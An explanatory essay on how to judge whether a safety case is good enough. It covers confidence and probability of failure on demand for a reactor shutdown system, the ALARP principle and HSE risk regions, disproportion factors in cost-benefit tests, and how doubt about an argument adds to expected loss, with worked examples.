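# How to judge whether a safety case is good enough: confidence and expected risk

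## What a safety case claims, and what accepting it means

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, and in several of these industries a regulator must accept the case before operation can start. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

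The stated use and environment are part of the argument. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a definition under which the system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment", so a good case for a pump in a waterworks is little evidence that the same pump is safe in a refinery. The word "adequately" also allows for some risk. Similarly, *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, adopts the international definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and someone has to decide whether to believe the argument that the system stays within that limit.

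### A shutdown system

A nuclear reactor may have a software-based shutdown system. Sensors track temperature and pressure, and when a reading passes its limit, the software must release the control rods to stop the chain reaction. Engineers call each occasion when the system is needed a demand. Demands are rare, but the system must work when one occurs. Engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a safety function fails on a single demand.

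Suppose the shutdown system must have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues use the same figure in their example, and note that such a requirement may come from the safety case for the wider system, which here is the whole plant. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a real reactor whose software-based protection system had the same design requirement. The licensing relied on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered a statistical demonstration of the figure as well.

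The top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the international definition in the SCSC guidance allows it to include how long it applies and under what conditions. Stated in full, the top claim would cover this version of the software, facing the kinds of demand this reactor produces, until the next modification.

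How would anyone support that? Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, build up a case of this type from random testing. Fitted to the shutdown system, with invented figures, it looks like this:

- Top claim: the shutdown system has a pfd below 1 in 1,000.
    - Subclaim: the system handled 5,000 test demands in succession without failure, and testers saw no other failures. Evidence: the test report.
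    - Subclaim: the test procedure was sound, with demands drawn at random in the proportions that the reactor would produce. Evidence: the test plan and an analysis of plant records.
    - Subclaim: the "oracle", the means of judging whether each response was correct, was sound. Evidence: a check of the oracle against the current requirements.
    - Subclaim: the software under test was the software in the plant. Evidence: version records.

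Evidence is the facts the case rests on, such as reports, measurements, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top-level claim. In this case the argument is mainly statistical. A system that failed once in every 1,000 demands would get through 5,000 random demands without a failure less than 1% of the time, so a run with no failures is strong evidence against a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse.

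Bloomfield and Rushby add side claims, which state the conditions under which a step of reasoning works. For example, a side claim might say that the statistical model fits the shutdown system, or that only the procedure, the oracle and the software version could spoil the testing. With side claims in place, a step can be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true. Without them, the step is inductive, meaning that the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps wherever possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Doubts remain, but they are now about whether each subclaim is true rather than about the reasoning, and a reviewer can find them there.

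Small changes in a claim's wording matter a good deal. Bloomfield and Rushby's imaginary analyst first writes that the system "passed N tests", then notices that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim therefore has to specify an unbroken run of N passes and no other failures. Evidence for the oracle needs similar care. If that evidence is good performance on the previous version of the system, it is worthless for any requirements that have changed since, even slightly.

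### Risk and the SIL bands

A system with a low pfd can still pose a high risk. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, defines risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by how often it occurs. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year on average, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 means one failed shutdown in 1,000 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a failed shutdown does to the people nearby, which the pfd does not measure.

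Engineers often state the required reliability as a safety integrity level, or SIL, a band from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. For functions that a plant calls on rarely, the bands are these:

| Level | Average pfd | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
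| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The shutdown system needs SIL 3 or better. (For functions in constant use, the standard has bands for dangerous failures per hour instead.) Bloomfield and colleagues observe that in practice people also use a SIL to indicate how confident they are in the judgement, and seem to expect more confidence at the higher levels. The same label then refers to both the system's reliability and people's confidence in that judgement.

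### Uncertainty about the system and uncertainty about the assessment

A pfd expresses uncertainty about which demand, if any, the shutdown system will fail on. Software fails systematically, the same way every time in the same circumstances, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make it fail or when the plant will produce them. Bloomfield and colleagues recall discussions from the 1970s in which sceptics argued that talk of software "reliability" was meaningless because the failures are systematic. Their argument overlooked the uncertainty about the inputs.

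The other uncertainty is about the assessment. The oracle may have been faulty and passed wrong responses as correct, or the test demands may have left out a combination of sensor readings that the reactor produces. The true pfd might then be 1 in 200, even though everyone involved accepted 1 in 1,000 in good faith. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their 2007 paper because they thought the field had long neglected this kind of doubt.

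The usual names are aleatory uncertainty, for chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, for gaps in what people know about it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain them with a coin. Even when a coin is known to be fair, the number of heads in 100 tosses is a matter of chance. If a stranger has just handed over the coin, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because it may not be fair. Not all writers divide the two in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby count the luck of a limited test run as aleatory, and keep "epistemic" for doubts such as whether the oracle is sound.

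The pfd can be read as a frequency, since one can imagine a long series of demands and count the failures. A 95% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 can't be read that way, because the claim is about this one shutdown system and is either true or false. The 95% is instead a subjective probability, a person's judgement of how likely something is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Confidence is the subjective probability that a claim is true in light of the evidence, and doubt is one minus confidence.

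Bloomfield and colleagues read all their probabilities, including the pfd, as degrees of belief. This lets them apply one set of rules to both test data and expert judgement, so an assessor can combine the two. For readers who want frequencies, Rushby suggests treating the actual system as a random pick from all the systems that the same requirements and development process might have produced. Confidence that the system has no faults is then the share of those possible systems that have none.

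Assessors' numerical confidence in the same system can differ widely. Bloomfield and colleagues took 12 experts through the description of a safety function, gave them extra information on request and had them discuss their decisions. Three put the failure rate very high, while the rest were about 90% confident that the system reached SIL 2 or better. Some critics question whether experts have a full set of probabilities in mind to report at all. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rate the weight of evidence as low, medium or high than put figures on it. These are good reasons to distrust precise figures but weaker reasons to abandon the concept of confidence, because an assessor who approves the shutdown system has acted as though the doubt were small, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

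### A probability inside the claim, a probability attached to it

"I am 95% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000" contains two probabilities. The 1 in 1,000 is the claimed limit on the shutdown system's pfd, and the 95% is the assessor's confidence in that claim. Reading another favourable test report raises the assessor's confidence but doesn't make the system more reliable. If an engineer repairs a fault, the actual pfd falls, even if the assessor never hears of it.

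Bloomfield and Rushby call a case explicit when the claim has a number in it, as this one does. In what they call an implicit case the claim is absolute, for example that the shutdown software has no faults, and the only probability is the one attached. An absolute claim can still lead to a pfd. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is free of faults, and judges that a faulty version would fail on 1 demand in 100. Software without faults does not fail, so by Rushby's formula the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. (He warns that a full treatment must justify holding the two beliefs apart.)

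Confidence becomes more confusing when the claim itself also includes a confidence level, as the international definition permits. A statistician may report "95% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000", assuming that the oracle was sound. An assessor who doubts the oracle might be only 80% sure that the pfd is that low. Anyone who sees a percentage in a safety case should find out which kind of confidence it expresses.

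With the same evidence, an assessor can be more confident in a weaker claim. Evidence that makes an assessor 95% sure of 1 in 1,000 might make the same assessor 99% sure of 1 in 100. Something like this happened with the protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, where according to Bloomfield and colleagues doubts about the software's development process led to a pfd claim ten times weaker. A safety case therefore needs to state both the claim and the confidence in it.

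### Who writes the case and who accepts it

The organisation that runs the system writes the safety case and owns it. *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls this organisation the "dutyholder" because the legal duties fall on it. Contractors may do much of the drafting, but the dutyholder must understand the case well enough to act on it and remains legally responsible. ONR also wants the people who will use the case, such as operators and maintainers, to help prepare it. The guide dates from June 2026 and replaces two older ones. It is part of an effort to turn safety cases from paperwork for the regulator back into practical documents for running a plant safely, which ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes as their original purpose.

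A safety case has to be written so that independent people, who may include the regulator, can review it. For a nuclear site, ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is adequate, as the site licence requires. Acceptance can also be a formal requirement. The SCSC guidance includes the rule that a British gas transporter cannot convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its case.

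Accepting a safety case is a decision to let the system run while some doubt remains. It does not make the top claim true or shift responsibility to the regulator. In the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a safety case should be cautious enough to give "the required level of confidence in the safety claims", but the principle gives no figure for that level. The final version is due in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

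### Three questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which in British law means, roughly, that the operator may reject a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The assessor can also ask how likely the top claim is to be true, or what loss to expect, which is the average harm over all the possibilities, weighted by probability, including the possibility that the top claim is false.

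A safety case can reach the required confidence, and the risk can be ALARP, while the expected harm is still well above what the designers allowed for. Take some invented figures for the shutdown system. The reactor needs one emergency shutdown a year, a failed shutdown does harm worth £1 billion, and the plant's designers have allowed for a pfd of 1 in 1,000, or £1 million of expected harm a year. Every remaining engineering measure would cost more than ten times the harm it could prevent, even on a pessimistic view, so the risk is ALARP. The assessor is 95% sure of the top claim, as the regulator requires. Suppose the pfd is 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 10 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 6 in 1,000. The expected loss is nearly £6 million a year, six times the allowance, and five-sixths of it comes from the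 5% chance that the claim is false. If the system could fail every time when the claim is false, which is the worst case that Bloomfield and colleagues consider, the chance of failure rises to about 51 in 1,000.

If the assessor were instead 99.9% sure of the claim and thought the pfd was actually about 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to about £200,000 a year, well inside the allowance. If an engineer then pointed out that a £20,000 sensor would halve that loss, the operator would still have to buy the sensor, even though the confidence was excellent and the expected loss was already acceptable.

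## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

The rule that would oblige the operator to buy the £20,000 sensor comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along a roadway when part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard clay, unsupported by timber or lining, and a fossilised tree had left a hidden, slippery fault inside it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner's only defence to a claim for damages was that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

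In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board, which owned the mine, argued that there had been no sign of the fault. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Only some roadways needed support, and the Board had never worked out whether this was one of them.

Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner such as the Board must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, before any accident happens. To escape liability, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. This test favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which an owner could refuse a measure that cost slightly more than it was worth. It also makes the owner prove the case for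 refusing.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same idea to nearly all work. It requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else the work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). According to *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by Britain's railway regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), SFAIRP is essentially the same as ALARP, and Asquith's judgment still defines it. The European Commission later argued that European law gave employers an absolute duty and that the British wording fell short of it. The European Court of Justice dismissed that challenge in 2007.

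### Three regions of risk

A test that only weighs costs against benefits puts no ceiling on risk. If every safety measure were ruinously expensive, a very dangerous plant could pass. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the 1974 Act, published a framework with upper limits for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE was responding to a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to the full range of hazards at work. For risks of death, it has these regions:

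| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk until any further measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Maintain the controls, and still take any step that is reasonably practicable |

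"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". In HSE's usage, it means that society will live with a risk to get a benefit, such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that someone is controlling the risk properly. HSE chose one in a million a year as the lower boundary because it is very small compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

The upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is acceptable. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture and related trades died at work, which was one of the worst rates in the country but still far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explains that it based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control.

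HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For a major industrial site, it considers an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. It is therefore based on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

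None of these figures appears in the 1974 Act. HSE calls them guidelines, and it published them to explain its own decisions rather than to instruct companies. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry has still widely adopted the document. A risk in the tolerable region is not automatically ALARP, although this is a common assumption. The activity may continue only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. The duty continues below one in a million, so an operator in the lowest region who finds a cheap and effective improvement still has to make it.

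### Good practice

Most decisions about safety measures involve no calculation. HSE expects every operator to match established good practice as a minimum, "irrespective of specific risk estimates". Good practice can come from legislation, official codes and guidance, technical standards or trade body guidance. If good practice requires a guard over a machine's moving parts, an operator can't leave it off by arguing that someone uses the machine for only a few minutes and the risk is therefore too small to matter.

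This shortcut exists because the people who established the practice should already have considered the risk, the cost and the technical difficulty. HSE tells its inspectors, in its current principles, that operators who follow relevant good practice need not repeat that work, though they still have the legal duty behind it. It also warns them that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good, and that good practice goes out of date when better technology arrives.

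Good practice is least likely to cover every risk at sites that need a safety case. HSE accepts that there may be no good practice that covers all the risks of a major-hazard site or a large new investment. For such cases, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, required the operator to answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The answer to the first is a list of possible measures. The answer to the second can be an engineering argument, but an operator who rejects a measure because it costs too much has to compare its cost with its benefit.

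### The cost-benefit test

The comparison needs a monetary value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the other £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output, medical care and legal work. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) describes the value of preventing a fatality as the value people place on small reductions in risk across a population. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose, so the value is not what an identified person's life is worth.

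Suppose that an accident at a chemical plant would kill 10 people, and that engineers estimate its frequency at 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant will run for another 30 years. An automatic shut-off valve would make the accident ten times rarer. With £2 million as a round value for each death prevented, the test goes as follows:

1. Without the valve, the expected number of deaths is 10 × 1/10,000 × 30, or 0.03.
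2. With the valve, the frequency falls to 1 in 100,000 a year and the expected number of deaths to 0.003.
3. The valve therefore averts 0.027 expected deaths.
4. At £2 million each, these are worth £54,000.
5. The operator works out the net cost of the valve over the same 30 years.
6. The operator divides the cost by the benefit. If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the operator must install the valve at any cost up to £540,000.

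A £300,000 valve costs more than five times what it saves, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator has to buy it. Using HSE's exact figure instead of the round one gives a benefit of about £61,000 and a ceiling of about £611,000.

The cost in step 5 includes installation, operation, maintenance, any production lost because of the valve, and shutting the plant down to fit it, although HSE expects the operator to use a planned shutdown where possible. The operator must subtract any savings from the valve, such as less damage to equipment. The example leaves out injuries and the cost of emergency services, and counting them would raise the benefit. It also treats a death in the thirtieth year as equal to one in the first.

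The factor of 10 in step 6 has a weaker basis than the rest of the calculation. In the Edwards case, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner should give to cost. HSE infers that the factor should rise with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case has settled the point. It gives no formula for the factor. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations that has also been withdrawn, set the factor at a minimum of 1, or possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at a minimum of 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. Inspectors used their judgement for risks in between.

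On that scale, the right factor for the valve depends on who the 10 people are. If they live beside the plant and are always within range, this accident alone gives each of them a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That is the limit for the public, so the guidance would have required a factor of at least 10. If they are workers with the same exposure, their risk is a tenth of the limit for workers, and the operator might have been able to justify a lower factor.

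Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has used a new cost-benefit tool to assess recommendations from accident investigators. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from the rail regulator following up its 2025 review, describes some of the resulting decisions. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, Network Rail decided to improve its management of trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. That measure passes even without a disproportion factor. After a collision at Salisbury, the company rejected changes to existing equipment that stops trains at red signals. It judged the changes not reasonably practicable, and it also concluded that they would not have dealt with the poor grip between wheel and rail that investigators had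 identified. If that engineering conclusion is right, no disproportion factor could justify the changes.

### A comparison of options

The sum for the valve shows only whether one available improvement is worth its price, not whether the plant is safe. The answer can change while the danger to the neighbours stays the same. For example, if the plant were due to close in 5 years instead of 30, the valve would avert only 0.0045 expected deaths. The ceiling would fall to £90,000, and the operator could refuse the £300,000 valve. The risk would then be ALARP, even though the neighbours would face the same yearly risk as before.

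HSE accepts that an old plant can be ALARP at a higher level of risk than a new one, because adding equipment later costs more than designing it in, the installation work can be dangerous, and the old plant has fewer years left to benefit. An operator could abuse this argument by extending a plant's life 5 years at a time and claiming at each extension that too few years remain to justify a safety improvement. HSE tells operators not to assess risk "in a slice of time", which gives an inspector grounds to object.

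An operator also can't show that a risk is ALARP by examining only the design it prefers. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, express this formally. Take a design *p* with cost *C*ₚ and risk *R*ₚ, where the risk is the expected harm in pounds, and let *D* be the disproportion factor. In slightly rearranged form, their condition is that *p* is ALARP if every safer design *q* satisfies

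*C*_q − *C*ₚ ≥ *D* × (*R*ₚ − *R*_q)

The condition requires every safer design to cost so much more that the extra expense is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. If a safer design is also cheaper, *p* fails. The condition compares designs with each other, not with a fixed level of risk, so the result depends on which designs someone has thought of, and an operator who thinks of fewer alternatives will find the condition easier to satisfy.

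The result also depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose the £300,000 valve is unavailable, and the operator can buy a basic alarm for £40,000, which halves the frequency of the accident, or a better valve for £400,000, which cuts it tenfold. The alarm averts harm worth £30,000 and the valve averts £54,000. Compared with the plant as it stands, the valve costs 7.4 times its benefit, which is within a factor of 10. Compared with the alarm, it costs £360,000 more for an extra £24,000 of benefit, a ratio of 15. Under Menon and colleagues' condition, the operator could stop at the alarm.

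Under HSE's rule, the operator would have to fit the valve. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation and require the one with the lowest remaining risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. It does not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". If inspectors allowed the step-by-step comparison, an operator could install something cheap first and then use it as a reason to refuse something better. An economist might still object that the last £360,000 adds very little safety.

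### Why each hazard can pass while the system fails

Menon and colleagues studied real safety cases from several industries and found a common argument that the risk of the whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. The cases typically didn't justify this step, which is often wrong.

One reason is that the cost of a measure can be spread over several hazards. Suppose a monitoring system costs £300,000 and averts £20,000 of expected harm from each of three hazards. An engineer who looks only at the first hazard compares £300,000 with £20,000, gets a factor of 15 and rejects the system. The engineers for the other two hazards do the same sum and also reject it. For the plant as a whole, the benefit is £60,000 and the factor is 5, so the operator should have bought the system. The plant is therefore not ALARP, even though each analysis was correct for the hazard it covered.

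Measures can also interfere with one another. Menon and colleagues give the example of a submarine, where a precaution against fire may increase the risk of drowning. They also point out that a safety case may rely on one operator's attention to protect against several hazards. That may be adequate for each hazard alone, but if several alarms sound at once, the operator may be unable to deal with any of them properly. A list of hazards may also be incomplete, or may treat two failures with a common cause as independent.

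Conversely, a system can be ALARP even though one of its parts is not. Armed forces can make training more realistic, for example by practising manoeuvres at night. This will cause more accidents in training but fewer on operations. On its own, the training isn't ALARP, because the organisers could make it safer by keeping to daylight. The total risk to personnel may still be lower with the night exercises. Menon and colleagues note that buyers of complex military systems often require a separate ALARP argument for each subsystem. The people responsible for training and for operations then cannot accept more risk in training to reduce the total, and may not know of each other's work.

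HSE agrees that operators must look at the "full picture" across the whole system instead of at hazards in isolation. It also wants them to look again at individual locations, because a measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere may be reasonable at the few places where the risk is high or the cost is low. The Court of Appeal had said much the same about the National Coal Board's roadways.

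HSE's advice is a little less straightforward when a safety measure creates new risks. A protective fan on scaffolding catches falling objects and so makes passers-by safer, but the scaffolders who put it up may fall. HSE treats the scaffolders' risk as a separate hazard, which the employer must also reduce until it is ALARP, and rules out the fan only if that risk would still exceed the risk the fan prevents. This works for a single pair of hazards, but when dozens interact, someone has to add up the total risk.

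Even a correct total doesn't determine who should bear the risk. Two designs may both be ALARP even though one protects the people in greatest danger and the other makes smaller improvements for everyone. Menon and colleagues call these approaches "fairness in outcome" and "fairness in improvement", and observe that ALARP guidance offers little help in choosing between them.

### Objections to the test

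The disproportion factor looks arbitrary. The operator of the chemical plant must buy the £300,000 valve if the factor is 10 but not if it is 5, and no court has said which is right. In guidance for chemical sites that is no longer in force, HSE wrote only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested" and that it was unclear how the factor should change with risk. Practice varies as a result, and ORR found in 2025 that railway companies did not test reasonable practicability consistently.

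HSE replies that estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and that mistakes kill more people when the risk is high, so the bias towards safety should grow with the risk. This is a good argument for a factor above 1, but not for choosing 10 over 5. Inspectors can look at the factors others have applied to similar hazards, but the exact number is a convention, and two competent operators could defend different ones. Dropping the factor would also be an arbitrary choice, because it amounts to using a factor of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision.

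Another complaint is that safety should not depend on wealth or on the state of technology. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one. But society's wealth does matter, because it affects the value placed on preventing a death. In a country where people could afford to value this at only £200,000, the ceiling for the valve would be £54,000 instead of £540,000. The limits for the unacceptable region give some protection, since they don't depend on that value, but they are so loose that few activities come near them.

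Advances in technology mostly raise the standard. When a sensor becomes cheaper or a better valve becomes available, an operator whose plant was ALARP last year may have to improve it this year, which a fixed numerical target would never require. The standard can also fall, but this is rare. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE expected operators to relax their controls only in exceptional cases, for example when new evidence showed that a substance was much less toxic than people had thought.

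The hardest cases for the test are very large losses with very small probabilities. For example, an accident that would kill 10,000 people might have an estimated frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. The expected number of deaths over 30 years is 0.03, the same as for the accident that kills 10. A measure that makes it ten times rarer is therefore also worth £54,000, and the ceiling with a disproportion factor of 10 is £540,000. The risk to any one person is far below one in a million a year, so it falls in the broadly acceptable region of the table. Many people would think that more than £540,000 should be spent to protect a town from destruction.

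HSE has given conflicting guidance on whether one large accident should count for more than several small ones that kill as many people in total. Its principles for inspectors say society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. But in its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE reported that research had cast doubt on building this aversion into the mathematics, and preferred to measure risk by expected deaths. It also extended the Canvey Island limit to accidents of other sizes in proportion, so that an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. On that basis the limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in a million a year, and the imaginary accident is well within it. Any extra weight for catastrophe has to come from the disproportion factor, or from a decision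 that some consequences are too extreme to allow at any probability. HSE says society does regard some risks that way, but gives no figure.

Nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 10 million a year against experience. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that such figures are guesswork because major accidents are too rare and too different from one another to provide the statistics needed. He gives the example of an extra brake light in a car's rear window. Even with plentiful data on road deaths, nobody could have calculated its benefit before enough cars had one, and drivers might have responded by following more closely. In his view, the law does not require operators to quantify risk or place it in a region. He writes that only the Offshore Safety Case Regulations ever required quantification, and they no longer do. He thinks operators should instead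 identify the foreseeable hazards and give reasons for accepting or rejecting each safety measure.

Miller is right that the law doesn't require a number, and HSE also accepts qualitative arguments. His method works well when a measure is obviously cheap or obviously useless. It helps less with the £300,000 valve. An operator who rejects the valve because of its cost has judged the accident too unlikely to justify the expense, and that judgement is harder to challenge without a number.

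His criticism counts more against the precision of the result. HSE's withdrawn guidance acknowledged that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. If the actual frequency of the accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 1,000 a year, the ceiling for the valve is £5.4 million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the ceiling is £54,000. When the uncertainty was that large, or the worst case would kill many people, the guidance told operators to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable on its face, without waiting for the calculation to justify it. Some engineers would also have operators spend money on increasing confidence in the estimate, under a companion principle called ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

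## From confidence in a claim to expected loss

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant thinks that the true frequency of the accident is equally likely to be the estimate, ten times higher or ten times lower. The expected benefit of the valve is then the average of its benefits at the three frequencies, which raises the ceiling on its price from £540,000 to about £2 million. The ceiling rises because a frequency ten times higher than the estimate adds far more expected harm than a frequency ten times lower removes.

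Doubt about the top claim of a safety case has a similar effect. An assessor can split the expected loss according to whether the claim is true:

expected loss = P(claim true) × expected loss if true + P(claim false) × expected loss if false

P(claim true) is the assessor's confidence and P(claim false) is the assessor's doubt. The equation follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any claim about any system. Confidence determines both probabilities, since they add up to one, but it doesn't determine either loss.

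### Equal confidence, unequal losses

Suppose there are three reactors like the earlier one. Each has one emergency shutdown a year, £1 billion of harm if the shutdown fails, and a top claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the pfd is exactly 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true.

| Plant | Confidence | pfd if the claim is false | Chance of failure on the next demand | Expected loss a year |
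|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 in 200 | 0.00104 | £1.04 million |
| B | 99% | 1 (certain failure) | 0.01099 | £11 million |
| C | 90% | 1 in 200 | 0.0014 | £1.4 million |

The assessor at plant A worries that the testers left out a few rare combinations of sensor readings. Even if they did, the system would still handle nearly every demand. The assessor at plant B worries that a contractor connected the software's output to the wrong terminals, in which case the control rods would never drop. The worry at plant C is the same as at plant A, but the evidence against it is weaker. A regulator who insisted on 95% confidence would accept plant B and reject plant C, although the expected loss at B is nearly eight times higher.

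The same equation in another form is:

expected loss = loss if true + doubt × (loss if false − loss if true)

At 99% confidence, the possibility that the claim is false contributes more than half of the expected loss if the loss from a false claim is more than 99 times the loss from a true one. At plant B, that ratio is 1,000. Ratios this high arise easily with very strong safety claims, because the stronger the claim, the smaller the loss if it is true.

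### Flawed arguments about catastrophes

The effect is largest when the claimed risk is tiny and the possible harm is enormous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report which concludes that the probability of some global catastrophe is one in a billion. They point out that the report can only give the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

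P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

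A sound argument guarantees its claim, so an assessor's doubt about the claim should never be greater than their doubt about the argument. It can be smaller, because the claim may still be true even if the argument is unsound.

To estimate how often careful arguments contain serious flaws, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, biomedical papers are not safety reports, and they accept that error rates may be lower in the hard sciences.

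Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics he used did not yet include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The probability that an argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation, based on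 studies of dosing errors in hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong.

Their main examples are particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation, relying on the observation that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the stars. If each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The estimate would then mean little unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

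The argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone able to consider the matter must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure. The example shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still be right about the danger. The probability of disaster given a flaw therefore matters as much as the probability of the flaw.

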